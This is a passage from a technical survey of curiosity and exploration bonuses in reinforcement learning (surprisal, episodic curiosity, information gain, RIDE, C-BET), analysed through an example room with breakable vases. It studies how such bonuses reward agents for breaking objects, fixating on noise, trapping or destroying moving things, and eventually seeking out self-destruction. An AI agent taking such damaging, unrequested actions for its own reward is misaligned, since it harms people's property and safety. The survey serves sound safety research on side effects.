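| Breaking a vase | 5 bits | 4 bits for each further vase |

The dial gives log₂ 8 = 3 bits the first time the agent reads it and nothing after that, because the reading never changes. The drawer gives 1 bit at first and nothing once the model has learnt how it works. The first breakage has a probability of 1/2 × 1/16 = 1/32, so it gives 5 bits. One of those bits comes from learning that vases break, which the model can predict from then on. The other log₂ 16 = 4 bits come from the pattern of shards, and no amount of learning removes them.

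With a perfect model, breaking all four vases earns the agent 16 bits. Over 100 training episodes, each with four new vases, it can earn 1,600 bits this way. The dial earns it 3 bits if the reading is the same in every episode, or 300 bits if each episode has a new reading. Walking around the room earns nothing. Counting full states made a breakage valuable because it made every cell new again. With surprisal, the agent earns the bonus only at the moment of breakage, because a good model can predict every later view of the shards.

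The exact comparison depends on the formula. If the program gives each of k equally likely outcomes its own entry in a list, with 1 for the outcome that occurs and 0 for the others, the best prediction is 1/k for every entry and the expected squared error is 1 − 1/k. The bonuses are then almost equal, at 0.94 for a breakage and 0.875 for the first look at the dial. But every later breakage earns the same bonus, while a second look at the dial earns nothing.

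An ideal ICM agent would do better with the vases and worse with the dial. The inverse model could infer that the agent knocked over a vase just from the vase being whole before and broken after, so it could ignore the pattern of the shards. Neither the shards nor the dial would then produce a bonus. If the agent could also kick the shards around, the inverse model would have to compare one pattern with the next, and the random part of the bonus would return.

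### Episodic curiosity: novelty as distance

The earliest proposed fix, according to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, was to reward the agent for reducing its prediction error over time. Random events then bring no reward because the agent's error on them never falls. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that nobody yet knew a computationally feasible way to measure such progress.

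Savinov and colleagues reward the agent for observations that take some effort to reach, rather than for prediction error. Their method, *episodic curiosity*, keeps a memory of observations from the current episode only. A network compares the current observation with each one in memory and estimates whether the agent could get from one to the other within k steps. If the network estimates that none are that close, the agent receives a bonus and stores the current observation in memory.

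The network trains on pairs of observations from the agent's own history. Pairs at most k steps apart are examples of "close", and pairs much further apart are examples of "far". Changing the television channel or firing a gun earns no bonus, because the new observation is only one step away from the old one.

In randomly generated mazes where agents never started near the goal and earned 10 points each time they reached it, the average scores were 8.6 with no bonus, 11.2 with ICM and 24.7 with episodic curiosity. A version of episodic curiosity that trained the comparison network alongside the policy scored 40.5. Savinov and colleagues also removed the task reward and measured how much of the maze the agents covered. ICM scored 72, less than the 191 scored by an agent with no bonus, while episodic curiosity scored 475. Without the gun, ICM still scored only 87, so firing was not its only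 problem.

Episodic curiosity removes the immediate bonus for breaking a vase, since the broken vase is one step away from the whole one, but it may still reward the breakage later. Suppose the ten cells of the example room form a row, with a vase beside cell 1, and k is 4. The agent starts in cell 1 and walks to the far end and back, and its memory keeps the views from cells 1 and 6. It then breaks the vase, for no bonus, and walks away again. When it reaches cell 5, the view is five steps from the nearest one in memory, because any route from a view with the vase intact must include breaking it at cell 1. The agent earns a bonus there and another in cell 10. Leaving a drawer open would have a similar effect.

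This calculation assumes that the network measures distance perfectly. A real network might fail to detect a small broken vase at the far end of a room and give no bonus. The network also learns only how far apart two observations are in time, not which came first. It would therefore treat the whole and the broken vase as close in both directions, even though the agent can't undo the break.

The bonus therefore rewards distant observations of both kinds and gives the agent less incentive to create noise on the spot. The agent earns a bonus for observing the dial only if the dial's cell is far enough from the places in memory. The reading doesn't matter unless the network happens to treat a new reading as a distant view.

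### Hindsight curiosity: novelty that makes sense afterwards

Jarrett and colleagues keep prediction error but try to remove the part that nobody could have predicted. In their example, a player bets that a hidden die will land on six and loses. The player could not have predicted the loss, but can infer afterwards that the die landed on one to five, and given that fact, the result follows from the rules. The loss is surprising, but more bets would not teach the player anything about the game.

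Their method gives the model a similar fact after each step. One network, the generator, looks at the state, the action and the outcome, and produces a summary Z of whatever was random. A second network, the reconstructor, then tries to work out the outcome from the state, the action and Z. If Z could simply copy the outcome, the reconstructor would never be wrong and the agent would never earn a bonus. The method therefore adds a second term, which measures how much Z depends on the state and action:

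bonus = (1/λ) × reconstruction error + dependence of Z on the state and action

The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms. Z should contain the roll of the die but nothing the agent could have known in advance. Jarrett and colleagues prove that, if the networks can represent the world exactly and training finds their best settings, both terms fall to zero even in a random world.

They applied this to BYOL-Explore and tested the result, BYOL-Hindsight, in mazes with different kinds of noise. BYOL-Hindsight reached all four checkpoints with drifting blocks, with random pixels that appeared on their own, and with pixels that appeared only when the agent chose the no-op. In the last maze, BYOL-Explore chose the no-op endlessly. This is an awkward case for impact penalties that treat doing nothing as harmless, because doing nothing switched on the noise.

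BYOL-Hindsight also scored far higher in Bank Heist and found most of the rooms in Montezuma's Revenge when the game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random. Each of these results comes from three training runs, and the results for a wider set of ten games come from only one. All of them measure exploration and score rather than damage, so a higher score in Bank Heist is no evidence that the agent dropped fewer bombs.

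In the example room, Z can record the pattern of shards. An agent that does not yet know that vases break still earns a bonus for the first breakage, and perhaps for several more if its model does not generalise between vases. Once it has learnt the rule, it no longer earns the recurring 4 bits. Hindsight curiosity rewards world-altering novelty only while the agent has something to learn about what its actions do. This incentive is much weaker than under plain surprisal, though even one breakage may be too many.

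The method may also remove the bonus for reading the dial. Jarrett and colleagues want to reward knowledge of "necessary truths about how the world works in general" rather than contingent facts about how it happens to be. If the dial shows the same value in every episode, the agent earns a bonus until the model learns that value. If each episode has a new, unpredictable value, Z can absorb it along with the shards. The agent would then earn no bonus for reading the dial, even though the information might be useful and harmless to get.

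### Do the bonuses change what agents finally do?

A bonus that fades during training might still change how the finished agent behaves. In *Minding Motivation*, Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes in MiniGrid. They compared agents trained without a bonus to agents trained with State Count, maximum entropy or ICM, and trained each type ten times on each of five maps. They also combined each bonus with Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), which adjusts the bonus so that, in theory, the best policy for the task is still the best when the bonus is included.

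To compare two agents, they recorded how often each one occupied each cell over 5,000 steps, added up the differences and divided by 5,000. They call the result policy divergence. It is 0 if both agents spent the same amount of time in each cell and 2 if they visited no cell in common. The table gives the average divergence from the agent with no bonus on four maps, first for the plain bonus and then for the bonus with GRM. In RedBlueDoors, the agent has to open a red door and then a blue one.

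| Bonus | DoorKey, small | Empty room | FourRooms | RedBlueDoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State Count | 0.40 / 0.37 | 0.42 / 0.79 | 0.62 / 0.72 | 0.50 / 0.61 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.43 / 0.48 | 0.77 / 0.78 | 0.84 / 0.67 | 0.99 / 0.55 |
| ICM | 0.31 / 0.49 | 0.27 / 0.32 | 0.76 / 0.74 | 0.77 / 0.63 |

Villalobos-Arias and colleagues conclude that the bonuses do change the final policy, but not always for the worse. In the small DoorKey map, two of the ten agents with no bonus never learnt the task, whereas all the ICM agents learnt it and settled on a nearly optimal route. In FourRooms, the ICM agents spent too much time in the first room and its neighbours, and seldom found the goal early in training. GRM did not keep behaviour the same in practice, which Villalobos-Arias and colleagues attribute to limited training time.

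Some of the divergence is probably due to chance. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues tuned the weight β separately for each map, and in RedBlueDoors they set it to one millionth for both ICM and maximum entropy. With such a small weight, the bonus has little influence unless its raw values are enormous, yet these two agents had divergences of 0.77 and 0.99. Differences between training runs may well explain much of that.

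The measure also records only where an agent stands. Like a count of positions, it would miss a broken vase.

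## Information-gain bonuses: paid for learning, by looking or by experiment

An *information-gain bonus* rewards an agent for how much an observation changes its beliefs, whereas a prediction-error bonus rewards it for being wrong, even if it learns nothing from the mistake. An agent that already knows the odds of a random event learns nothing about them from one more outcome, so in principle it gets no information-gain bonus for observing it. But an agent that does not yet know whether vases break can get a bonus by breaking one.

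### Measuring a change of belief

Let Θ stand for whatever the agent is unsure about. Before an observation o, the agent gives each possibility θ a probability p(θ), and afterwards a probability p(θ | o). The information gain is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* (KL) from the new beliefs to the old ones:

information gain = Σ p(θ | o) × log₂ [p(θ | o) / p(θ)]

The sum runs over all possibilities. It is zero if the beliefs stay the same and positive if they change. The first reading of the dial in the example room gives 3 bits, the same as its surprisal.

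Kaelbling and colleagues' tiger problem shows how the measure treats unreliable evidence. The first growl moves the agent's belief from 0.5 to 0.85, a gain of 0.39 bits. If the second growl comes from the other side, the belief returns to 0.5. The agent is now less certain, but its belief has changed again, so it gains another 0.49 bits. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) defines information gain as the fall in the agent's uncertainty, which would make the second growl worth −0.39 bits. For any action, the two definitions have the same average over the observations the agent expects, but they can differ sharply for a single observation.

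An agent that is choosing an action does not yet know what it will observe, so it has to use this average. The average is the *mutual information* between Θ and the observation O:

expected information gain = I(Θ; O) = H(O) − H(O | Θ)

Here H(O) is the entropy of the observation under the agent's current beliefs, and H(O | Θ) is the entropy that would remain if the agent knew Θ. Suppose one fruit machine pays out at random half the time, and the agent knows this. A second machine pays out either always or never, and the agent considers both possibilities equally likely. The agent predicts even odds of a payout on either machine, so the first play of each has a surprisal of 1 bit. On the random machine, the expected information gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits, because knowing how the machine works would not help predict the outcome. On the second machine, it is 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

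### Facts about the present and rules about what happens next

An agent can be unsure about the present state of the world, S, or about the rules that govern how the world responds, Θ. The *chain rule* of information theory divides the expected gain between them:

I(S, Θ; O) = I(S; O) + I(Θ; O | S)

The first term is what the observation reveals about the present state, and the second is what it adds about the rules once the agent knows that state. Reading the dial gives the agent information only about the state, while knocking over a vase that may or may not be fragile also gives it information about the rules.

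Agents can often learn about the present state by looking, but they may have to intervene to learn a rule, since an undisturbed room doesn't show what a knock does to a vase. However, an agent has to open a shut drawer to see what is inside. It can also learn how a vase would respond to a knock without touching it, by reading a label that says "toughened glass" or watching someone else drop it.

Schwartenbeck, Passecker and colleagues (2019), in *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration*, make much the same division between "hidden state exploration" and "model parameter exploration" in a model of human and animal behaviour. Not knowing whether there is milk in one's tea is uncertainty about a hidden state, and not knowing what milky tea tastes like is uncertainty about a parameter. In another of their examples, a bird reduces its uncertainty about a hidden state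 by first flying to a vantage point to find its prey.

A simulated rat in a T-shaped maze illustrates parameter exploration. One arm holds a small, certain reward, and the other holds a large reward with an unknown probability. If the rat knew that this probability was 0.5, trying the second arm would be risky and the rat would learn nothing from it. A rat that is unsure of the probability has a reason to try the arm, because keeping a tally of wins and losses gradually reduces its uncertainty.

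The rat learns about a parameter just by walking into an arm of the maze. Schwartenbeck and colleagues assume it already knows how its actions change its state, so it only has to learn which outcomes go with which places. Their division therefore differs from the one between looking at the world and changing it, although the two overlap when the unknown parameter concerns the effect of an action.

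The boundary between S and Θ also depends on how the designer builds the model. The model could treat a vase's fragility either as part of the rule for what happens when the agent knocks it over or as a hidden property of that vase. This choice affects the bonus because many programs reward only information about S or only information about Θ.

### VIME and ensembles

*VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) presents an information-gain bonus for simulated robots with continuous states and actions. Exact counts are impractical for such robots. One simulated walker's states and actions have 26 dimensions in total, so a table with just ten bins per dimension would need 10²⁶ entries.

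VIME's forward model is a *Bayesian neural network*, which represents each weight by a mean and a standard deviation instead of a single number. The standard deviation measures the uncertainty about that weight. After each step, the program estimates how far the new transition would shift these means and standard deviations. The bonus is the KL divergence between the shifted weight distribution and the old one. Exact Bayesian updating is generally intractable, so the program approximates it with a single optimisation step.

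Houthooft and colleagues then divide the bonus by a running average of the median gains in earlier attempts. A typical step can therefore still receive a large bonus late in training, when the model has little left to learn. They argue that this is harmless because the differences between steps disappear, so the agent has no reason to prefer one step over another.

VIME was tested on tasks with rare rewards, such as driving a car that earns a point only when it escapes from a valley. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their movements almost never reached the goals, and VIME performed significantly better.

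VIME rewards only information about the rules, and assumes the agent can see the full state. As with hindsight curiosity, the agent would therefore get no bonus for reading a dial that changes at random between episodes, once the model has learnt that the dial is unpredictable. It would still get a bonus for finding out what a knock does.

VIME can calculate the bonus only after the agent has acted. Caron and colleagues describe a way for the agent to estimate it before acting. Several neural networks, called an *ensemble*, learn from the same experience and predict the result of an action. The expected information gain is the entropy of their averaged prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions, which measures how much the networks disagree.

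Suppose half the networks predict with probability 1 that a vase will break, and the other half predict with probability 1 that it will survive. The averaged prediction is even odds, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each individual prediction has an entropy of 0, so the expected gain is 1 bit. Now suppose every network predicts that the vase will break and gives equal probability to the same 16 patterns of shards. The averaged prediction and each individual prediction all have an entropy of 4 bits, so the expected gain is 0.

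*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar et al., 2020) presents Plan2Explore, which combines an ensemble with planning. The agent practises inside its learned model, looking for sequences of actions that lead to states where the networks' predictions disagree. Because these predictions may disagree about what happens when a vase breaks, the agent can plan to break one before it has ever touched a vase, whereas a count-based agent has to break its first vase by chance before it can earn the bonus.

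### When noise stops paying

*Knowledge-seeking agents* are a theoretical version of the same idea. They have no task reward and try only to find out which of all computable environments they are in. Laurent Orseau, who developed the first of them with Mark Ring, told the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013) that this agent works only in deterministic environments and suffers from the noisy-TV problem in random ones.

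This agent seeks entropy, so it maximises H(O) and ignores H(O | Θ). The two approaches agree in a deterministic environment, where H(O | Θ) is zero because knowing the rules would make every observation predictable. In a random environment, noise distracts the entropy-seeking agent from working out which environment it is in, according to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015).

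In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) replaced entropy with information gain and showed that the new agent does not treat noise as information. *AIXIjs* (2017) demonstrates the difference in a grid world with a noise-emitting tile next to the starting position. Two entropy-seeking agents stopped exploring and watched the tile, while the information-gain agent ignored it because the noise did not change its beliefs about the environment.

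Orseau and colleagues also showed that their agent avoids inescapable traps, which makes sense for an agent that values future learning. But a broken vase is not such a trap, because the agent can still learn about something else.

Caron and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, an information-gain bonus fades to zero as the agent gathers data, even if the world remains random. The value of each policy then approaches its value under the task reward alone. For one common type of model, they also calculated how fast the bonus can shrink, which depends on the number of input dimensions divided by the smoothness of the true dynamics. Halving the bonus takes 16 times as much data if this ratio is 2, and 1,024 times as much if it is 8. The bonus may therefore influence the agent for a long time in a complicated world.

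They tested the idea on the car in the valley, with random noise added to its motion. As they repeatedly updated the model, expected information gain fell towards zero, while prediction error and entropy levelled off at higher values. They then gave planning agents up to 1,000 steps to solve the task.

| Bonus | Solved, noise varies with position and speed | Solved, noise is the same everywhere |
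|---|---|---|
| Expected information gain | 18 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Entropy | 8 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

Planning mattered as well. When the noise was the same everywhere, an agent with the information-gain bonus but no planning scored no better than a random one. In a set of mazes, planning without the bonus made little difference either. These experiments show that information gain can help an agent navigate, but little about side effects, because the car in the valley task had nothing to damage.

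In practice, information gain can still reward noise. Mantiuk and colleagues also tested an agent based on DreamerV3, which learns a model of its world from images. In a harmless grid world where walls moved at random, the agent rarely reached the goal because it fixated on the walls. They conclude that information gain often fails to separate what the agent could learn from what is random.

The kind of information they measured may partly explain this. Their bonus for this agent compares what its model infers about the current state after seeing an image with what it predicted beforehand. A new image reveals where the walls are now, however well the agent understands that they move at random. The agent can therefore keep gaining information about the state as long as the world keeps changing, even though information about the rules eventually runs out.

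Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Information is Power*, define a similar state-information bonus and keep it separate from information about the model. They warn that an agent may cause chaotic events whose outcomes it only partly understands. The agent ends up less certain, but it earns more reward because it gains more information than it would by standing still.

Mantiuk and colleagues also tried to offset the risks of curiosity with *empowerment*, a reward for being in states where the agent's actions have many different and predictable results. In their world of ice and lava, a simple agent seeking only empowerment stayed where it started and never died. An agent seeking both empowerment and information gain made more discoveries per death than one seeking information gain alone, because it explored most of the map but avoided places once it recognised that it could not control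 what happened there. Control in this experiment meant keeping its footing, but in a world with movable objects, a reward for control could also encourage the agent to interfere with them.

### What the dial and the vases pay

Suppose the agent in the example room does not know whether the vases are fragile or tough, and considers the two equally likely. A fragile vase breaks when the agent knocks it over, and a tough one survives. As before, the agent sees only whether each vase is whole or broken. Its bonus is β times the information gain in bits.

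| What the agent does | Information gain | Vases broken on average |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the dial | 3 bits | 0 |
| Knocks over one vase, if all four share the same fragility | 1 bit | 0.5 |
| Then knocks over the other three | 0 bits | 1.5 |
| Knocks over all four, if their fragilities are independent | 4 bits | 2 |

If the agent believes that all the vases share the same fragility, it expects to learn nothing more after the first knock and has no reason to continue. If it believes their fragilities are independent, it expects to gain 1 bit from each vase and has a reason to test all four. The room and the bonus formula are the same in both cases, so the difference in damage comes from the agent's prior beliefs.

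Those beliefs matter even more over many episodes. If all vases share one fragility that never changes, the agent can gain only 1 bit over 100 episodes, and it breaks at most one vase to do so. If every episode brings four new vases with independent fragilities, it can gain 400 bits, breaking about 200 vases. An agent with a simpler model might treat each breakage as a coin toss. Once it had learnt that about half of all vases break, it would have no more information to gain, even though it still wouldn't know whether the next vase was fragile.

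The bonus and the damage also depend on how sure the agent already is. An agent that is 90% sure a vase is fragile expects to gain only 0.47 bits from knocking it over, and will break it nine times out of ten. That is nearly two broken vases per bit, compared with half a vase per bit at even odds. But the bonus for each knock is also smaller, and it falls to 0.08 bits at 99% certainty. An agent that already knows that vases break gets no bonus for breaking one, so a designer can reduce the incentive by giving the agent this knowledge in advance, for example by letting it practise in a simulator.

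This protection applies only to information about rules. If the agent can see how the shards lie, a bonus for information about the present state rewards it for learning which pattern they form. An agent that knows all four vases are fragile can then earn 16 bits by breaking them, the same as with plain surprisal.

### What looking cannot teach

An agent cannot answer some questions about rules by watching, however long it watches. Suppose a lamp and a heater in another room are both on half the time and both off the other half, and they always appear to change at the same moment. Either the lamp controls the heater or the heater controls the lamp, and the agent considers the two equally likely. Both explanations give every observation the same probability, so by Bayes' rule the agent's beliefs stay at even odds, and a thousand more observations provide 0 bits about which is true.

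The agent can learn which device controls the other with one intervention. When both are on, it turns off the lamp. If the heater also goes off, the lamp controls the heater. If the heater stays on, it controls the lamp. The agent gains 1 bit of information and can then turn the lamp back on.

An agent can sometimes find causes just by looking. With three or more variables, the pattern of correlations can reveal the direction of an effect, and the agent can also learn by watching someone else intervene, for example by turning off a lamp. But observational data often fit several causal explanations equally well, and more data of the same kind will not show which one is correct.

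*On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary to Identify All Causal Relations Among N Variables* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2005) gives the number of experiments an investigator needs, assuming no hidden common causes, no feedback loops and no bias in the choice of samples. If each experiment can randomise any number of variables, log₂ N + 1 experiments are enough and, in the worst case, necessary. If each experiment can randomise only one variable, the number rises to N − 1. With 16 variables, the investigator needs up to five experiments in the first case and up to 15 in the second.

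Running fewer experiments does not necessarily mean less disturbance, because each of the five may change many variables at once. The harm also depends on what each experiment does, since a single test of a vase's strength may destroy it, while fifteen flips of a light switch may have no lasting effect.

### A guarantee that requires trying everything

Much of reinforcement learning assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other, and so can recover from any mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) drop this assumption in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They study *asymptotically optimal* agents, which, in any environment with computable probabilities, eventually do as well as possible from whatever state they are then in. An agent stuck in a trap can still meet this standard if it eventually does as well as the trap allows.

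Their proof also assumes that, in the true environment, no course of action brings the agent near-maximal reward forever. They call this the No Heaven Assumption. The argument then has two steps.

The first shows that the agent must try everything again and again. Suppose it has tried some course of action 50 times and never tries it again. All its experience so far also fits an environment in which the 51st attempt leads to maximal reward forever. This environment is computable, so the guarantee covers it. The agent would fall short there, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. The same reasoning applies after any number of attempts.

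The second step applies this to danger. Suppose the agent keeps having opportunities to act in a way that has at least a 1% chance of destroying it. It must take such opportunities infinitely often, so its chance of survival is at most 37% after 100 attempts and about 0.004% after 1,000, and tends to zero as the attempts continue. The agent can avoid this only if destruction becomes inaccessible, meaning that it no longer has any recognisable opportunity to bring it about. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its power to act before it could no longer destroy itself.

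The theorem applies to any event, not just the agent's destruction. If an agent with this guarantee keeps getting chances to break a certain vase, it will eventually break it. The theorem does not predict when this will happen, and it does not apply to agents without the guarantee, which probably include most agents that people train.

Exploring for information gain does not keep an agent safe. BayesExp and Inq, two agents known to be asymptotically optimal, decide when to explore by estimating how much they would learn. Their exploration fades because the information available to them is finite, but Cohen and colleagues show that both still end up destroyed or incapacitated. They explore long enough to discover what every sequence of actions does, including the dangerous ones.

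An agent can avoid this fate by giving up the guarantee of asymptotic optimality. AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises its expected reward given its prior beliefs, may stop exploring when the likely benefit no longer outweighs the expected loss of reward. In one example, a familiar action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action may give a reward of 1 from some unknown moment onwards, or may never give any. At the start, trying the second action once raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. After a failure at step 100, another attempt is worth less than 0.46, so the agent does better to stay with the familiar action. It may then miss a better reward forever, which asymptotic optimality does not allow.

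Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions and is more likely to do so when it expects to learn more. They prove that, in the long run, Mentee performs at least as well as its mentor and its probability of deferring falls to zero. Information gain determines when Mentee explores, but because the mentor chooses the actions, a mentor who never breaks vases would not break one during exploration. This does not settle what Mentee does when it pursues its own reward.

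### Learning where things are by stopping them

When something moves on its own, an agent can keep track of it by watching it or by stopping it. Rhinehart and colleagues gave agents both options. One of their environments has an empty room and a room with five moving particles. The agent sees only a small area around itself, and it can "tag" a particle to stop it permanently.

The agent with the state-information bonus looked for the particles and watched them, but generally left them alone. In a shooting game, it turned until a monster was close and then kept the monster in view. This is observation-seeking behaviour, but it may depend on the environments, where stopping a particle or shooting a monster removes a source of information. The environments had no object that, like a vase, produces new information when the agent breaks it.

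The main method in the paper, called IC2, rewards the agent for stable beliefs:

reward = −KL(current belief ‖ average belief so far in this episode)

The agent loses reward when its current belief differs from those it held earlier in the episode. If its model keeps track of particles out of view, the agent still loses reward while hiding in the empty room, because their positions become less certain over time. It loses less by finding the particles and stopping them. A separate exploration policy gathers data where the predictions of an ensemble of models differ, to make sure that the agent's model includes the particles.

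IC2 agents found and tagged the particles, shot the monsters and froze a bouncing box. Agents trained with an earlier method that rewarded only predictable observations tended to hide from moving objects. Agents rewarded for stable beliefs, with a bonus for state information, tended to trap the box against a wall without freezing it. Rhinehart and colleagues suggest that these agents let the box keep moving a little because the movement provided information. The results come from three training runs per method, with 50 test episodes each.

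An IC2 agent reduces uncertainty partly by removing the thing it was uncertain about. It could learn where a particle goes by watching it, but tagging the particle stops its motion, so the knowledge the agent gains depends on a change to the world part. In the example room, where nothing moves on its own, the agent would probably have little reason to do more than read the dial. If someone put a cat in the room, the agent could become more certain of the cat's location by shutting it in the drawer. Rhinehart and colleagues warn that, without safeguards, such an agent may learn to trap or destroy living things, unless it estimates that cooperating with them would better reduce its future uncertainty.

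## Bonuses that pay for changing the world

The bonuses described so far reward an agent for changing the world only if the change is also rare, hard to predict or informative. A *change-based bonus* rewards the change itself, according to its size or rarity. This is useful because in many tasks an agent can't make progress until it picks up a key or opens a door. Two such bonuses, RIDE (2020) and C-BET (2021), measure change by comparing observations, so they can also reward an agent for moving around without changing anything in the world.

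### RIDE: a bonus for large changes

RIDE stands for "Rewarding Impact-Driven Exploration". Raileanu and Rocktäschel designed it for worlds that a program generates anew for each episode, where counts give an agent little guidance because almost every state is new. RIDE uses the same kind of feature network φ as ICM. ICM's bonus is the distance between the features of the next state and a prediction of them, whereas RIDE's depends on the distance between the next state's features and those of the state before:

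bonus = ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ / √N(s′)

Here N(s′) is the episodic count of the new state. A perfect forward model would reduce ICM's bonus to zero but not RIDE's, because opening a door changes the features no matter how predictable the result is.

The count discourages the agent from repeating a reversible change. Suppose opening or shutting the drawer in the example room moves the features by a distance d. An agent that did nothing else for 100 steps would earn 100d without the count, but only about 25d with it. When Raileanu and Rocktäschel removed the count, their trained agent went back and forth between two states in a twelve-room maze and visited at most ten different states per episode, compared with about 100 under the full bonus. The count does not discourage breaking a vase, because each breakage takes the agent to a state it has never visited, where N(s′) is 1.

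After 50 million frames of training in generated mazes with no task reward, RIDE's agent explored all ten rooms of a new maze, while agents with count, RND and ICM bonuses reached only the fourth, third and second rooms, respectively. The gap was much smaller when the maze stayed the same in every episode.

### An open door also reveals a room

Raileanu and Rocktäschel recorded the average bonus for each kind of action over 100 episodes in a seven-room maze. The three bonuses have different scales, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

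| Bonus | Opening a door | Turning left or right | Moving forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIDE | 0.0490 | 0.0071 | 0.0181 |
| RND | 0.0032 | 0.0031 | 0.0026 |
| ICM | 0.0055 | 0.0052 | 0.0056 |

The RIDE agent received a bonus 2.7 times as large for opening a door as for moving forward, and 6.9 times as large as for turning. With RND and ICM, the bonus varied much less between actions. Raileanu and Rocktäschel conclude that RIDE rewards interaction with objects the agent can control. The 2026 paper *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* similarly describes RIDE as favouring transitions "both novel and causally influenced by its decisions". But an agent's decisions also cause its own steps and turns, so this description covers changes to the agent as well as to the world.

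The table has a similar ambiguity. Agents in these mazes cannot see through closed doors, so opening one changes the door and also reveals part of the next room. The distance between the features includes both effects, and the averages do not separate them. A fairer test would include a door that opens onto a blank wall, and a corner where the agent can see a new room without opening anything. Raileanu and Rocktäschel also report that RIDE rewards entering new rooms, which requires no further change once the door is open.

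RIDE's results from a different maze come closer to separating the two effects, because the agent also handled keys and balls there, and picking up a key changes the world without opening a view into another room. The average bonus was 0.0005 for opening a door, 0.0004 for picking up a key or ball, and 0.0003 for all other actions. Interactions still had higher bonuses, but the gap is far smaller than in the seven-room maze. Because the figures are rounded to one significant digit, the true bonus for picking up a key or ball could be anywhere from about 1 to 1.8 times the bonus for other actions.

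### C-BET: a bonus for rare changes

C-BET, short for "Change-Based Exploration Transfer", rewards rarity instead of size. Parisi and colleagues keep one count for states and another for changes, and combine them:

bonus = 1 / (N(s′) + N(c))

N(s′) is the count of the state s′ that the agent reaches, and N(c) is the count of the change c that took it there. The bonus is large only if both counts are small, and it is highest, at 0.5, when the state and the change are both new.

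Parisi and colleagues write that they "penalize actions not affecting the environment". The formula is never negative, so the penalty is a smaller reward. Suppose C-BET ran in the example room and counted changes to the world part, with every action that left that part unchanged counted in a single "nothing changed" class.

| What the agent does | N(s′) | N(c) | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps into a new cell, its 99th action that changed nothing | 1 | 99 | 0.01 |
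| Breaks its first vase | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Breaks a second vase, if every breakage counts as the same change | 1 | 2 | 0.33 |
| Opens the drawer for the first time | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Shuts the drawer, returning to a state for the tenth time | 10 | 1 | 0.09 |

The first broken vase earns 50 times as much as the new cell. They would earn the same under a plain count of full states. Entering the dial's cell earns just 0.01, even though reading the dial gives the agent 3 bits of information. Opening the drawer earns as much as breaking a vase, so the bonus ignores whether a change is reversible. It also rewards making a mess more than tidying up. Shutting the drawer is as new a change as opening it, but it returns the agent to a familiar state and earns less than a fifth as much.

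Each count resets to zero at random, with a probability of 0.001 per step, because the bonus would otherwise fade and leave the agent nothing to learn from. Parisi and colleagues chose random resets over episodic ones to avoid a bias towards loops. In their example, an agent can go either to a dead end or to two states that it can move back and forth between. If the counts reset at the start of every episode, the pair always offers the larger total bonus, and the agent never visits the dead end. But random resets also renew the incentive to break vases, because a change that the agent has made many times becomes new again about once every 1,000 steps.

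### The program counts changed views

In practice, C-BET does not have access to the world part. It joins four views, facing north, east, south and west, into a panorama, and c is the difference between the panoramas before and after an action. Turning on the spot doesn't alter the panorama, so it counts as no change, but a step forward generally does alter it. In the example room, a step that changed the panorama in a new way would earn 0.5, as much as breaking the first vase. This fits poorly with the claim by Parisi and colleagues that moving around produces no change.

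Their experiments show the effect. When they rewarded agents only for rare changes between panoramas, ignoring state counts, 58% of the agents' actions were steps forward. When they rewarded changes between single forward views instead, 70% of actions were turns, because turning reliably changes such a view. Both results would be expected if the bonus rewarded looking. With the full C-BET formula, 52% of actions were steps forward and 24% were attempts to pick up, drop or toggle something.

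### How often the agents interfered

Parisi and colleagues tested whether an interest in rare changes carries over to new places by first training agents on intrinsic bonuses alone. In the main design, an agent practised in three kinds of maze in turn, and the researchers then placed it in ten kinds, seven of them new. They ran each method seven times.

The *unique interactions* metric counts the times an agent picks up, drops or toggles something and produces a change it has not produced before. An agent that kept picking up and dropping the same key in the same cell would score only two. This metric is a closer measure of world-altering novelty than coverage of observations or positions, but it does not record whether the agent could undo the change.

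C-BET agents had the most unique interactions, and reached the goal at least sometimes in all ten kinds of maze before any training on the task. RIDE, ICM and RND agents did little better than random ones. Averaged over three ways of choosing the practice mazes, C-BET succeeded in 34% of episodes, compared with 28% when the bonus used only the state count, with the same random resets, and 18% when it used only the change count. Rewarding rare changes therefore helped, but only when combined with a reward for reaching rare states.

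The ordinary count baseline, whose bonus contains no term for change, is the most informative comparison for side effects. In the mazes where it had practised, the count agent usually interacted little and succeeded often. Most of its interactions took place in unfamiliar mazes with keys hidden in boxes, where it seldom succeeded. Some of the difference may reflect the number of objects in those mazes, but anyone who tested the agent only in familiar mazes would still have underestimated how much it would interfere elsewhere. Noise during practice also increased interaction. When the practice maze contained the randomly coloured ball described earlier, the count agent chose the action that recoloured it 22% of the time, up from 6% without the ball, while C-BET's share rose from 6% to 13%.

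RIDE's poor performance conflicts with the original results. Raileanu and Rocktäschel found that its bonus remained comparatively high after 100 million frames, but Parisi and colleagues found that it quickly decayed. They attribute the decay to the simple dynamics of the mazes, which the networks learn before the policy has had time to explore. Another possible reason is that training the forward model also adjusts the feature network, which can reduce the model's error by shrinking all the features together. The distances between states would then shrink too, even though the agent's actions changed the world as much as before.

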